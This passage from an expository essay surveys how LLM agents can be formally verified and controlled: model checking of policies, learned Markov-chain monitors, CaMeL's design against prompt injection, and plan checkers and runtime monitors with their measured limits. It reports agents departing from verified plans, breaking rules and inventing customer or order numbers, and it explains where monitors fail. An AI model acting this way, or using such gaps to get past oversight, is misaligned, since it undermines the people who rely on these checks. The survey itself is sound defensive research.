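NEXPTIME-hard means, roughly, that the search can take exponential time even for a machine that can guess the right text and only has to confirm it. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) shows that for state space models, a rival to the transformer, the problem is also undecidable in general but becomes decidable with a limited length or a fixed number of bits.

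Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange used a simplified form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs different parts of a text. They left open whether the undecidability also holds for softmax attention, the form that most real models use. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proved that it does, even for networks with two attention layers and no information about word order. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) showed that softmax transformers can carry out any computation if they can write down unlimited intermediate steps. Neither result applies directly to a real model, because its context window is bounded.

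*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) bears most directly on whether a finite model exists. It proves that every fixed-precision transformer of the kind it studies has an equivalent finite automaton, even for texts of unlimited length. But for some transformers whose size grows only polynomially with a number n, the automaton needs at least about 2^(2ⁿ) states, which is more than 10³⁰⁸ when n = 10.

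Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one input is EXPSPACE-complete. Soundness for arbitrary workflow nets is in the same class, yet checkers handle industrial diagrams in milliseconds, so the worst case alone doesn't rule out a practical check. But those diagrams are small and mostly regular, while a large language model has billions of weights and no known structure that would make exhaustive search feasible. Bergsträßer and colleagues observe that tools for verifying simpler neural networks have improved substantially over the last decade, but verifying transformers remains largely infeasible.

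### Asking the model once in every state

If an agent can reach only a few situations, a checker may not need to analyze the network. It can give the language model each situation and record what the model does. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents a tool that works this way.

One of the test cases is Frozen Lake, a game on a 4×4 grid whose cells are numbered row by row, from 0 at the top left to 15 at the bottom right. The agent starts in cell 0 and has to reach a frisbee in cell 15 without falling into the holes in cells 5, 7, 11 and 12. The ice is slippery, so the agent goes in the chosen direction only a third of the time. Otherwise it slips to either side with equal probability. A move off the grid leaves it where it is.

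The tool first prompts the model with the rules, the current position (cell 0) and a request for one move. Suppose the model returns UP. The edge of the grid blocks the upward move and a slip to the left, so the agent stays in cell 0 with probability 2/3 and slips right into cell 1 with probability 1/3. Cell 1 is new, so the tool queries the model for a move there next, and it continues until it finds no new cells. The result is a Markov chain of everything that can happen when this model plays. Storm then computes the probability that the agent ever falls into the water.

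For the model Mistral 7B, the tool found four states and ten transitions. Under the rules of the game, only one policy without falls fits these numbers, which is to answer UP in every cell of the top row:

| Cell | Answer | Stays | Slips left | Slips right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | UP | 2/3 | – | 1/3 |
| 1 | UP | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | UP | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | UP | 2/3 | 1/3 | – |

The agent never falls in because it slides back and forth along the edge forever. The proof covers infinitely many possible games and took four questions and half a second. But the agent also never reaches the frisbee, just as the deadlocked invoice process avoids wrong payments by never finishing.

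Changing one of the model's outputs can raise the probability of eventually falling into a hole from 0 to 1. If the model output LEFT for cell 3, the agent would slip down into the hole in cell 7 a third of the time, and it would keep returning to cell 3 until it fell in.

Gross and colleagues tested five small language models on this game and two others. In one, a taxi must reach a gas station before it runs out of fuel, and in the other, a trader must avoid bankruptcy. For comparison, they also checked policies trained specifically for each game. The table gives the probability of failure:

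| Policy | Out of fuel | Into the water | Bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained for the game | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

The language models played badly, but the check worked. The largest chain had 691 states and took about eleven minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, took more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake.

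### The conditions for an exact check

The method requires the rules of the environment, including the probability of every outcome. A programmer can write these down for a frozen lake, but nobody has them for an environment that includes a mailbox, a manager and a bank.

The same prompt must also always get the same answer. Language models normally choose tokens partly at random, so Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes the same construction for policies that choose actions at random. The chain then includes each possible action with its probability, but the software Gross and colleagues used to run the models didn't provide those probabilities.

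The result applies only to the exact combination of prompt, model and parser that was checked. The parser is the program that turns the model's answer into a move. If it can't read an answer, a default move replaces it, which happened twice with DeepSeek-R1 in the taxi game. The firm would have to repeat the check whenever it reworded the prompt or switched to a newer model.

For an office agent, the hardest condition to meet is that the policy must have no memory. In Frozen Lake, the prompt gives only the current position, so how the agent got there doesn't matter. An invoice agent usually sees the whole conversation so far, including every tool call and reply. If each call can return one of ten replies, there are 10²⁰ possible histories after 20 steps, and the model might act differently after each one. Querying the model on all of them would take about three million years at a million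 queries per second.

A developer can avoid this growth by limiting what the agent remembers. Suppose the surrounding program deletes the conversation after every step and tells the model only whether the invoice has been matched, whether it has been approved and whether it has been paid. These three yes-or-no facts have eight possible combinations, so they multiply the number of states by at most eight. The agent would lose information that might matter, such as a manager's remark that the supplier has changed banks. The program would also have to reduce each incoming email to one of a few categories, because otherwise the emails alone would create too many possible prompts to manage.

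### Checking a simpler policy instead

Another option is to have the language model write a small policy in advance and let that policy run the agent. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), the language model writes all the weights of a small neural network directly as numbers, without any training. This is possible because a few artificial neurons can express an exact rule. If relu(z) stands for the larger of z and 0, then for whole numbers f and c

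relu(f − c + 1) − relu(f − c)

is 1 when f is at least c and 0 otherwise. One more neuron can combine two such tests into "both are true", which is enough for a rule like "pay if the invoice is matched and approved".

Storm then checks the small network in the known environment. If the network fails the check, the language model receives the computed probability and can change the weights. Gross tried this with two recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, in three simulated environments. In all 18 runs, the first network already achieved the best possible probability. The small models of 2025 did much worse when they chose every move themselves, although the two experiments are not directly comparable.

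In a further test, the policy had to keep a reserve of fuel. In one run, the language model revised the network to match a list of optimal actions more closely. Agreement rose to 98.4%, but the network now violated the fuel requirement. One round of feedback from Storm corrected the violation.

The idea of checking a simpler stand-in for a learned policy is older than language-model agents. In 2018, Osbert Bastani and colleagues presented VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network. A decision tree is a series of tests, such as "is the speed above 30?", that ends in an action. During training, the tree controls the system and learns from the action the network would have taken in each situation. Training gives the most weight to situations where a wrong action would do the most harm. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites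 two later methods by Delgrange and colleagues that also derive simpler policies from trained ones and give formal guarantees.

If the tree replaces the network, the check applies to the policy that runs. If the network still makes the decisions and the tree only describes it, any disagreement between them weakens the result. If they agree on 99% of decisions, they would differ at least once in about 18% of runs of 20 independent decisions. The disagreements might also fall where the rule matters, as with the network that was 98.4% accurate and still broke the fuel requirement.

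Decision trees suit policies that depend on a few measurements. An invoice agent reads free text, so another program would first have to extract the facts the tree tests. That program would probably be a language model too, and checking the tree would not catch its extraction mistakes.

### Learning a model from recorded runs

When engineers can't query the policy in every state, they can estimate a Markov chain from records of the agent's behavior. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) does this for household robots and self-driving cars. It uses the chain in a monitor, a program that watches the agent during execution and can intervene.

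An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. For a robot that cooks, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Three facts give at most eight states. ProbGuard then counts how often the agent moved from one state to another. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and in 31 of those cases the stove was on in the next state. The estimated probability of that transition is 31/184, or about 17%.

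A transition that never occurred in the records could still happen, but the chain would give it a probability of zero. To correct this, ProbGuard can add one to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible. If three transitions were possible from the kitchen state, one that had never occurred would then get a probability of 1/187.

While the agent runs, ProbGuard computes the probability that it will stay safe from its current state on. If this falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The researchers tested both responses on household tasks with a simulated robot controlled by GPT-4o mini:

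| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting prevented most unsafe runs but also stopped most of the work from getting done. With warnings, far more got done, though about one run in seven was still unsafe.

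In the driving tests, ProbGuard warned before every violation. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation. A threshold of 0.7 gave earlier warnings in several scenarios but also flagged every safe drive.

### What an estimated chain can prove

With enough recorded runs, a learned chain comes with a statistical guarantee. If p is the true probability of staying safe and p̂ is the estimate, the guarantee has the form

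Pr(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

The researchers calculated how many runs they would need for an error of at most ten percentage points with 95% confidence (ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05). The household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. For driving, 185 to 1,016 runs would be enough for a weaker guarantee. The researchers used 30 runs for each task or scenario, and they present the results as evidence that the monitor is useful, without claiming the guarantee.

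Even the full guarantee would be too weak for the rule "no payment before approval". If the estimated probability of a violation were zero, the agent could still break the rule in up to 10% of runs. Watching 30 runs without a violation supports almost the same conclusion, because an agent that breaks the rule 9.5% of the time would complete 30 runs without a violation one time in twenty. A smaller margin of error requires many more runs, and no finite number of runs can show that the agent never breaks the rule.

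The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant about the agent's past. Suppose an invoice agent's records include 100 invoices that were matched but not approved, and the agent paid one of them anyway because the email was marked "urgent". If urgency isn't among the chosen facts, the chain gives every such invoice a 1% chance of improper payment. A fraudster who marks every email "urgent" might succeed every time. More records of ordinary invoices would make the 1% estimate more precise without revealing the problem. Wang, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover errors from a poor choice of facts.

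### Which version of the objection holds

The objection that a learned policy has no finite model to check is literally false, because every deployed language model is a finite object. For a memoryless policy in a small, known environment, a program can build the relevant model and check it exactly. The undecidability results don't change this, because they depend on unlimited inputs and growing precision.

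The objection holds in practice for an agent that reads arbitrary text and remembers its conversation. The complete model exists, so the Model premise is true in principle, but the Decision premise fails because no computer could search that model in time. Keeping only the most likely tokens, imitating the policy with a decision tree, or estimating a Markov chain from records makes the model small enough to search, but leaves out things the agent might do, so the Model premise fails instead.

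A learned policy can be modeled as a free choice among all its tools, as in a fixed workflow. This model is small and includes every possible tool call. But if the agent can use the bank at any moment, the checker will always find a run with an unapproved payment. The check can succeed only if the surrounding program withholds the payment tool until the manager has approved the payment. The proof then depends on that program and doesn't require a model of the learned policy.

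## Whether execution keeps to the checked plan

When a compiler turns a checked model into a program, the program determines what the computer does next. An agent that writes a plan can still depart from it. The invoice agent might write "read, match, ask the manager, pay", and the plan might pass every check. But if the agent then picks its actions one at a time, it could pay without asking the manager, because only the language model's tendency to follow its own notes keeps it to the plan. A developer can instead have an ordinary program execute the plan and use language models only to fill in values.

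### An interpreter that runs the plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), has an ordinary program execute the plan. Its purpose is to protect agents from prompt injection, in which a model mistakes text in an email or a web page for instructions. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the mechanism with a short program. A similar one for the invoice agent might look like this:

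```
invoice = get_latest_invoice("Acme")
details = ask_reader_model("Find the amount and the account", invoice)
if ask_manager(details):
    pay(details.account, details.amount)
```

A language model writes this program using only the user's request and the available tools, so no invoice can influence what it writes. An interpreter then runs the program line by line. At the second line, it calls a separate language model, which reads the invoice and returns an amount and an account number in a fixed format. This second model has no tools, and the model that wrote the program never receives its output.

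*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting property control-flow integrity. The program fixes in advance which tools to call, and in what order, for every possible set of results. A result can select a branch that the program already contains, but it cannot add a step. If the interpreter is correct, every run is therefore a trace of the plan, as in trace refinement. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* also shows that this guarantee does not automatically extend to a system in which one agent calls another as a tool.

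The program fixes the steps but not the values, so the account number could still come from a forged invoice. CaMeL's interpreter therefore labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and anything computed from a value inherits its labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. A policy for *pay* might require a person's approval unless the account number comes from the firm's own records. Willison points out that someone has to write and maintain these policies, and that people who must approve too many requests start to approve everything.

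*AgentDojo*, the benchmark used to test CaMeL, has 97 tasks such as managing email, online banking and booking travel. Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) later ran CaMeL with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49 of the 97. In some failures the program ran but did not do what the user wanted, and in others the policies blocked it.

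*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo's 21 tasks in the workplace chat program Slack, CaMeL completed 4 to 6 with its policies on, depending on the model, and 13 to 17 with them off. The interpreter ran a fixed program in both cases, so most of the loss on these tasks came from the restrictions on data.

A fixed program is suited to checking before execution because the checker can examine the same text that will run. Nikolaou and colleagues built a system that translates each CaMeL program into a finite-state machine and checks it with a model checker before any tool runs. To test it, they wrote seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts, and a program that broke each one. One program cut a computer off from the network without approval, and another opened a ticket and never closed it. The model checker caught all seven faulty programs, while a simplified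 version of the checks CaMeL makes at each tool call caught one. The team had deliberately chosen mostly rules that CaMeL can't express, so the comparison shows what checking the whole plan adds, but not how often real plans are faulty.

A fixed program is at a disadvantage because it has to anticipate everything. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, applied the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo, and roughly half of each program consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used. They report that the design keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models when a task counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. The figure with one attempt, 28%, is more relevant to an agent that makes payments, because it can't try five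 times and keep the best result.

### A plan that only guides

A model that chooses each step itself can respond to surprises, but it may also depart from the plan when nothing is wrong. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, measured how much of a deadlock check survives in such a system. Claude Opus 4.6 designed protocols for groups of agents that share locks and exchange messages. A model checker searched each protocol for deadlocks and a few other faults, and Opus repaired whatever it found. All 48 protocols passed after at most four repairs. The researchers then compared four ways of running the agents, each over 432 runs with GPT-5 mini:

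| Arrangement | Deadlock or livelock | All objectives met |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol in the prompt | 21.1% | 69.7% |
| Protocol in the prompt, plus a monitor | 8.8% | 81.5% |
| A mediator handles all locks and messages | 4.5% | 44.7% |
| Chat room without a protocol | 32.6% | 29.3% |

When the agents had the protocol only in their prompts, more than a fifth of the runs got stuck, although the protocols themselves could not deadlock. The checker had not tested for livelocks, so a few of the stuck runs may have followed the protocol. The monitor rejected any lock or message that the protocol did not include, but it did not enforce the order of the steps. Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining deadlocks to agents taking steps out of order. The mediator allowed the fewest deadlocks, but it could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly, so it often left work unfinished.

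The check was still useful. In a separate comparison of 15 tasks under the same monitor, 14.1% of runs with a checked protocol got stuck, compared with 31.1% of runs with an unchecked one.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found that checking the plan helped much less with rules about conduct. In this system, a language model writes a plan with branches, and an automatic verifier tests whether every tool call is allowed, whether the plan can get stuck, and whether every path obeys the firm's rules. The agent then sees the remaining steps as a flowchart but may do something else. On 50 airline-service tasks, agents with an unchecked plan broke the rules 13 times with GPT-5.4 mini and 27 times with Gemini 3 Flash. Checking the plans reduced these numbers only to 10 and 24. Adding a monitor and ready-made sub-plans for standard procedures reduced both to zero.

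Most of the remaining violations probably happened because the agent departed from its plan, not because the plan was faulty. With the sub-plans, GPT-5.4 mini produced a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 planning attempts, yet without the monitor it still broke the rules 12 times. Passing the plan check also isn't strictly required, since after eight failed retries the agent goes ahead with the best partly verified plan and relies on the monitor. For high-stakes work, Soteria has a strict mode that permits only the steps the plan allows at that point.

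### A new plan needs a new check

A passing result applies only to the plan the checker examined. If the bank rejects a payment and the agent rewrites its remaining steps, the earlier result does not cover the new steps. *Agentproof* lists such changes during a run as a threat to its guarantees. Nikolaou and colleagues check every repaired program before it runs. Soteria writes and checks a new plan each time the user replies, which is expensive. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria cost an average of about $0.80 per airline task, compared with $0.32 for an agent without safeguards.

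The checker also has to take into account what the agent has already done. Suppose the firm allows the agent to pay each invoice at most once. The agent pays an invoice, the bank's confirmation gets lost, and the agent writes a new plan: read, match, ask the manager, pay. The new plan contains only one payment, so it passes when checked alone, but carrying it out would pay the invoice twice. If h is the list of actions so far and π is the new plan, the checker has to test whether the combined sequence hπ satisfies the rule. An automaton makes this easy, because the search can start from the state the automaton reached after h. Here that state is *paid*, so the *pay* in the new plan violates the rule.

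Checking each new plan does not guarantee that the task will end, since an agent could keep replacing one safe plan with another. A single limit for the whole run, like the one Bhardwaj and colleagues place on repairs, would prevent this.

### What can change after the check

An agent can follow its plan exactly and still do harm if circumstances have changed since the check. Suppose a manager approves an invoice on Monday, a colleague changes the supplier's bank account on record on Tuesday, and the agent pays the new account on Wednesday. Approval came before payment, as the rule requires, but the manager approved payment to the old account. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

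The agent could instead pay the account that the manager saw, but if the supplier really has changed banks, the money goes to the wrong account. A better solution is to attach the approved account number to the payment request and have the payment system refuse the request if the record now shows a different one. The comparison and the payment have to be a single operation that nothing can interrupt, or the record could change between them.

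Nikolaou and colleagues tried to move CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo security policies from each tool call to the planning stage, and fully succeeded with 22. The other six depend on information available only during the run, such as who can read a shared file at that moment, so a plan check cannot replace the checks at each call.

The World premise also fails if a tool does more than its label indicates. Soteria gives each tool a contract with preconditions and postconditions, as Lean4Agent does for steps. In He and colleagues' example, a payment tool requires a positive amount and a valid payment method, and returns a confirmation number. A tool that also saved the new account as the supplier's default would satisfy this contract, but the plan check would not account for the change. If a result violates the contract, Soteria stops the run because the plan check relied on that contract, but the tool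 has already acted by then.

### Bringing the world into the proof

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), propose to include the surroundings in what a verifier checks. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
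- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may also establish only that a violation is sufficiently unlikely.

Soteria has the same three parts on a small scale. Its world model is the tool contracts, its specification is a set of 24 to 41 formulas per domain, and its verifier is a program called Dafny. Writing the formulas took a few hours per domain, with help from a language model. But this world model covers only a set of tools and the data they return. For the invoice agent, a full world model would also have to cover the bank, the supplier, the manager and anyone who might send a forged invoice.

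Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such models are out of reach for open settings. A proof about symbols applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe it correctly. Nobody has a complete set of rules for a human body or a society, and even if we did, we couldn't measure the starting conditions precisely enough. Dickson also doubted that AI would remove these obstacles in time to help. AI systems have since become much better at proving theorems, which makes the verifier's task easier, but better proving doesn't show whether a world model is accurate.

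The world model does not have to be complete to check safety properties, because an over-approximation can be enough, as with a workflow graph. But a model that allows too much is useless. If the model allows anyone to send an approval message, the checker will always find a run in which a fraudster approves the invoice.

Another reply is to choose narrower settings. Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple led at the British research agency ARIA, aimed at bounded applications such as running an electricity grid. Its design also includes a monitor that switches control to a simpler backup system if events differ from the model's predictions.

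The strength of Dickson's objection depends on the rule. The rule "The payment system receives no order without a recorded approval" concerns an interface the firm controls, so a model with a few states is enough. But "The firm never pays a fraudster" depends on who is behind an account number, which no available model covers.

### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor can enforce a rule such as "no payment before approval" by running the rule's automaton alongside the agent and blocking *pay* while the automaton is in the state *closed*. It doesn't need a plan or a model of the agent. If every payment has to go through the monitor, the rule holds for any plan, model or sequence of choices.

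*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it sees only the steps taken so far and can only halt the run. Suppose such a monitor halts exactly the runs that violate a property P. It must halt each of them after some finite beginning α. Because its decision depends only on α, it also halts every other run that starts with α, so all of those runs must violate P too. A safety property is one for which every violating run has such a beginning.

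Even some safety properties, such as "pay within 30 days", can't be enforced by stopping the agent, because stopping it on day 31 doesn't pay the supplier.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed in *Edit Automata* (2005) that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can also suppress or insert actions. A monitor could hold back a payment order until the approval arrives, or send the manager a reminder if the agent forgot to.

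AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun introduced in 2025, applies these ideas to language-model agents. Each rule names a triggering event, one or more conditions to test, and a response. A rule for the invoice agent might run when the agent calls *pay*, test whether an approval for that invoice is on record, and stop the call if not. Other responses include asking a person, having the model reconsider, or performing a different action. In its developers' tests, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents.

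A monitor works only as well as its rules. When He and colleagues compared their system with AgentSpec on the airline tasks, the agent using Claude Opus 4.6 broke the rules 11 times without safeguards and 7 times with AgentSpec. Dantas and colleagues consider monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety, but note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a task. ProbGuard warns further ahead, but its warnings are only as good as its estimated probabilities.

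Checking the plan helps where a monitor is weak. For example, one rule in the Soteria tests requires an agent that has written a file to read it back. A monitor that only blocks actions can prevent a bad write, but it cannot make the agent read the file. The verifier can reject any plan that can complete successfully without this step. The agent might still skip the step, so Soteria also checks for unmet obligations at the end of the task.

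A plan check can also find a dead end before the agent has done anything irreversible. Without the check, the invoice agent might tell a supplier that the money is on its way before finding that the monitor blocks the payment.

### When blocking leaves the task undone

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, studied whether blocking unsafe actions leads to tasks that are both safe and complete. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop and has to follow written rules, for example to verify the customer's identity before changing an order. The tasks were 50 from the airline and 115 from the shop. Two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, attempted each task three times in three arrangements, which gives 2,970 runs:

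- The model acted directly.
- The model first planned each action, and a verifier could reject it on general grounds.
- The verifier also had the benchmark's safety rules.

The verifier was the same language model with a different prompt. After a rejection, the agent could revise its action, but after three rejections in a row, the last version went through anyway. A separate program then searched the records for violations. The table compares acting directly with the arrangement in which the verifier had the rules:

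| Model and domain | Safe and complete, no verifier | Safe and complete, with verifier | Complete but unsafe, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.6% |

The verifier intercepted up to 94.1% of the actions that broke a rule, with the highest rate for GPT-OSS-20B in the shop domain. Yet fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safe and complete in all but one of the settings. GLM-4-9B reached 5.3% in the airline domain with the verifier that lacked the rules.

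Even without a verifier, only 0% to 2.6% of tasks ended safe and complete, so these numbers don't show that blocking ruined tasks that would otherwise have gone well. Runs in which the verifier rejected an action but no tool reported an error completed the task 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither problem. Blocking neither helped nor hurt the agents much, but the arrangements with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as those without one.

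The 94.1% is also hard to reconcile with the 20.9% of tasks in the same setting that ended complete but unsafe, perhaps because the audit counted violations that the verifier did not recognize. Made-up customer or order numbers were by far the most common violation in that setting, and Sah and colleagues write that verifiers that only read text have difficulty identifying where a number came from. They recommend a conventional program that accepts only identifiers found in earlier tool results, much as CaMeL tracks the source of each value.

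Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest grade of certainty because it rests on a single unreplicated study. Later results with stronger models and a different design are much better. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 52% of tasks without a violation when it had no safeguards and 88% with Soteria. On the shop tasks, the figures were 46.5% and 90.4%. The researchers counted violations using the same formulas that Soteria's monitor enforces, so the absence of violations with Soteria follows largely from its design. The completion rates are more informative because the benchmark measures completion separately.

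The advantage was smaller on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many tool calls. Without safeguards, Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of 43 tasks, but only 11.6% without a violation. With Soteria, it completed 18.6%, all without a violation.
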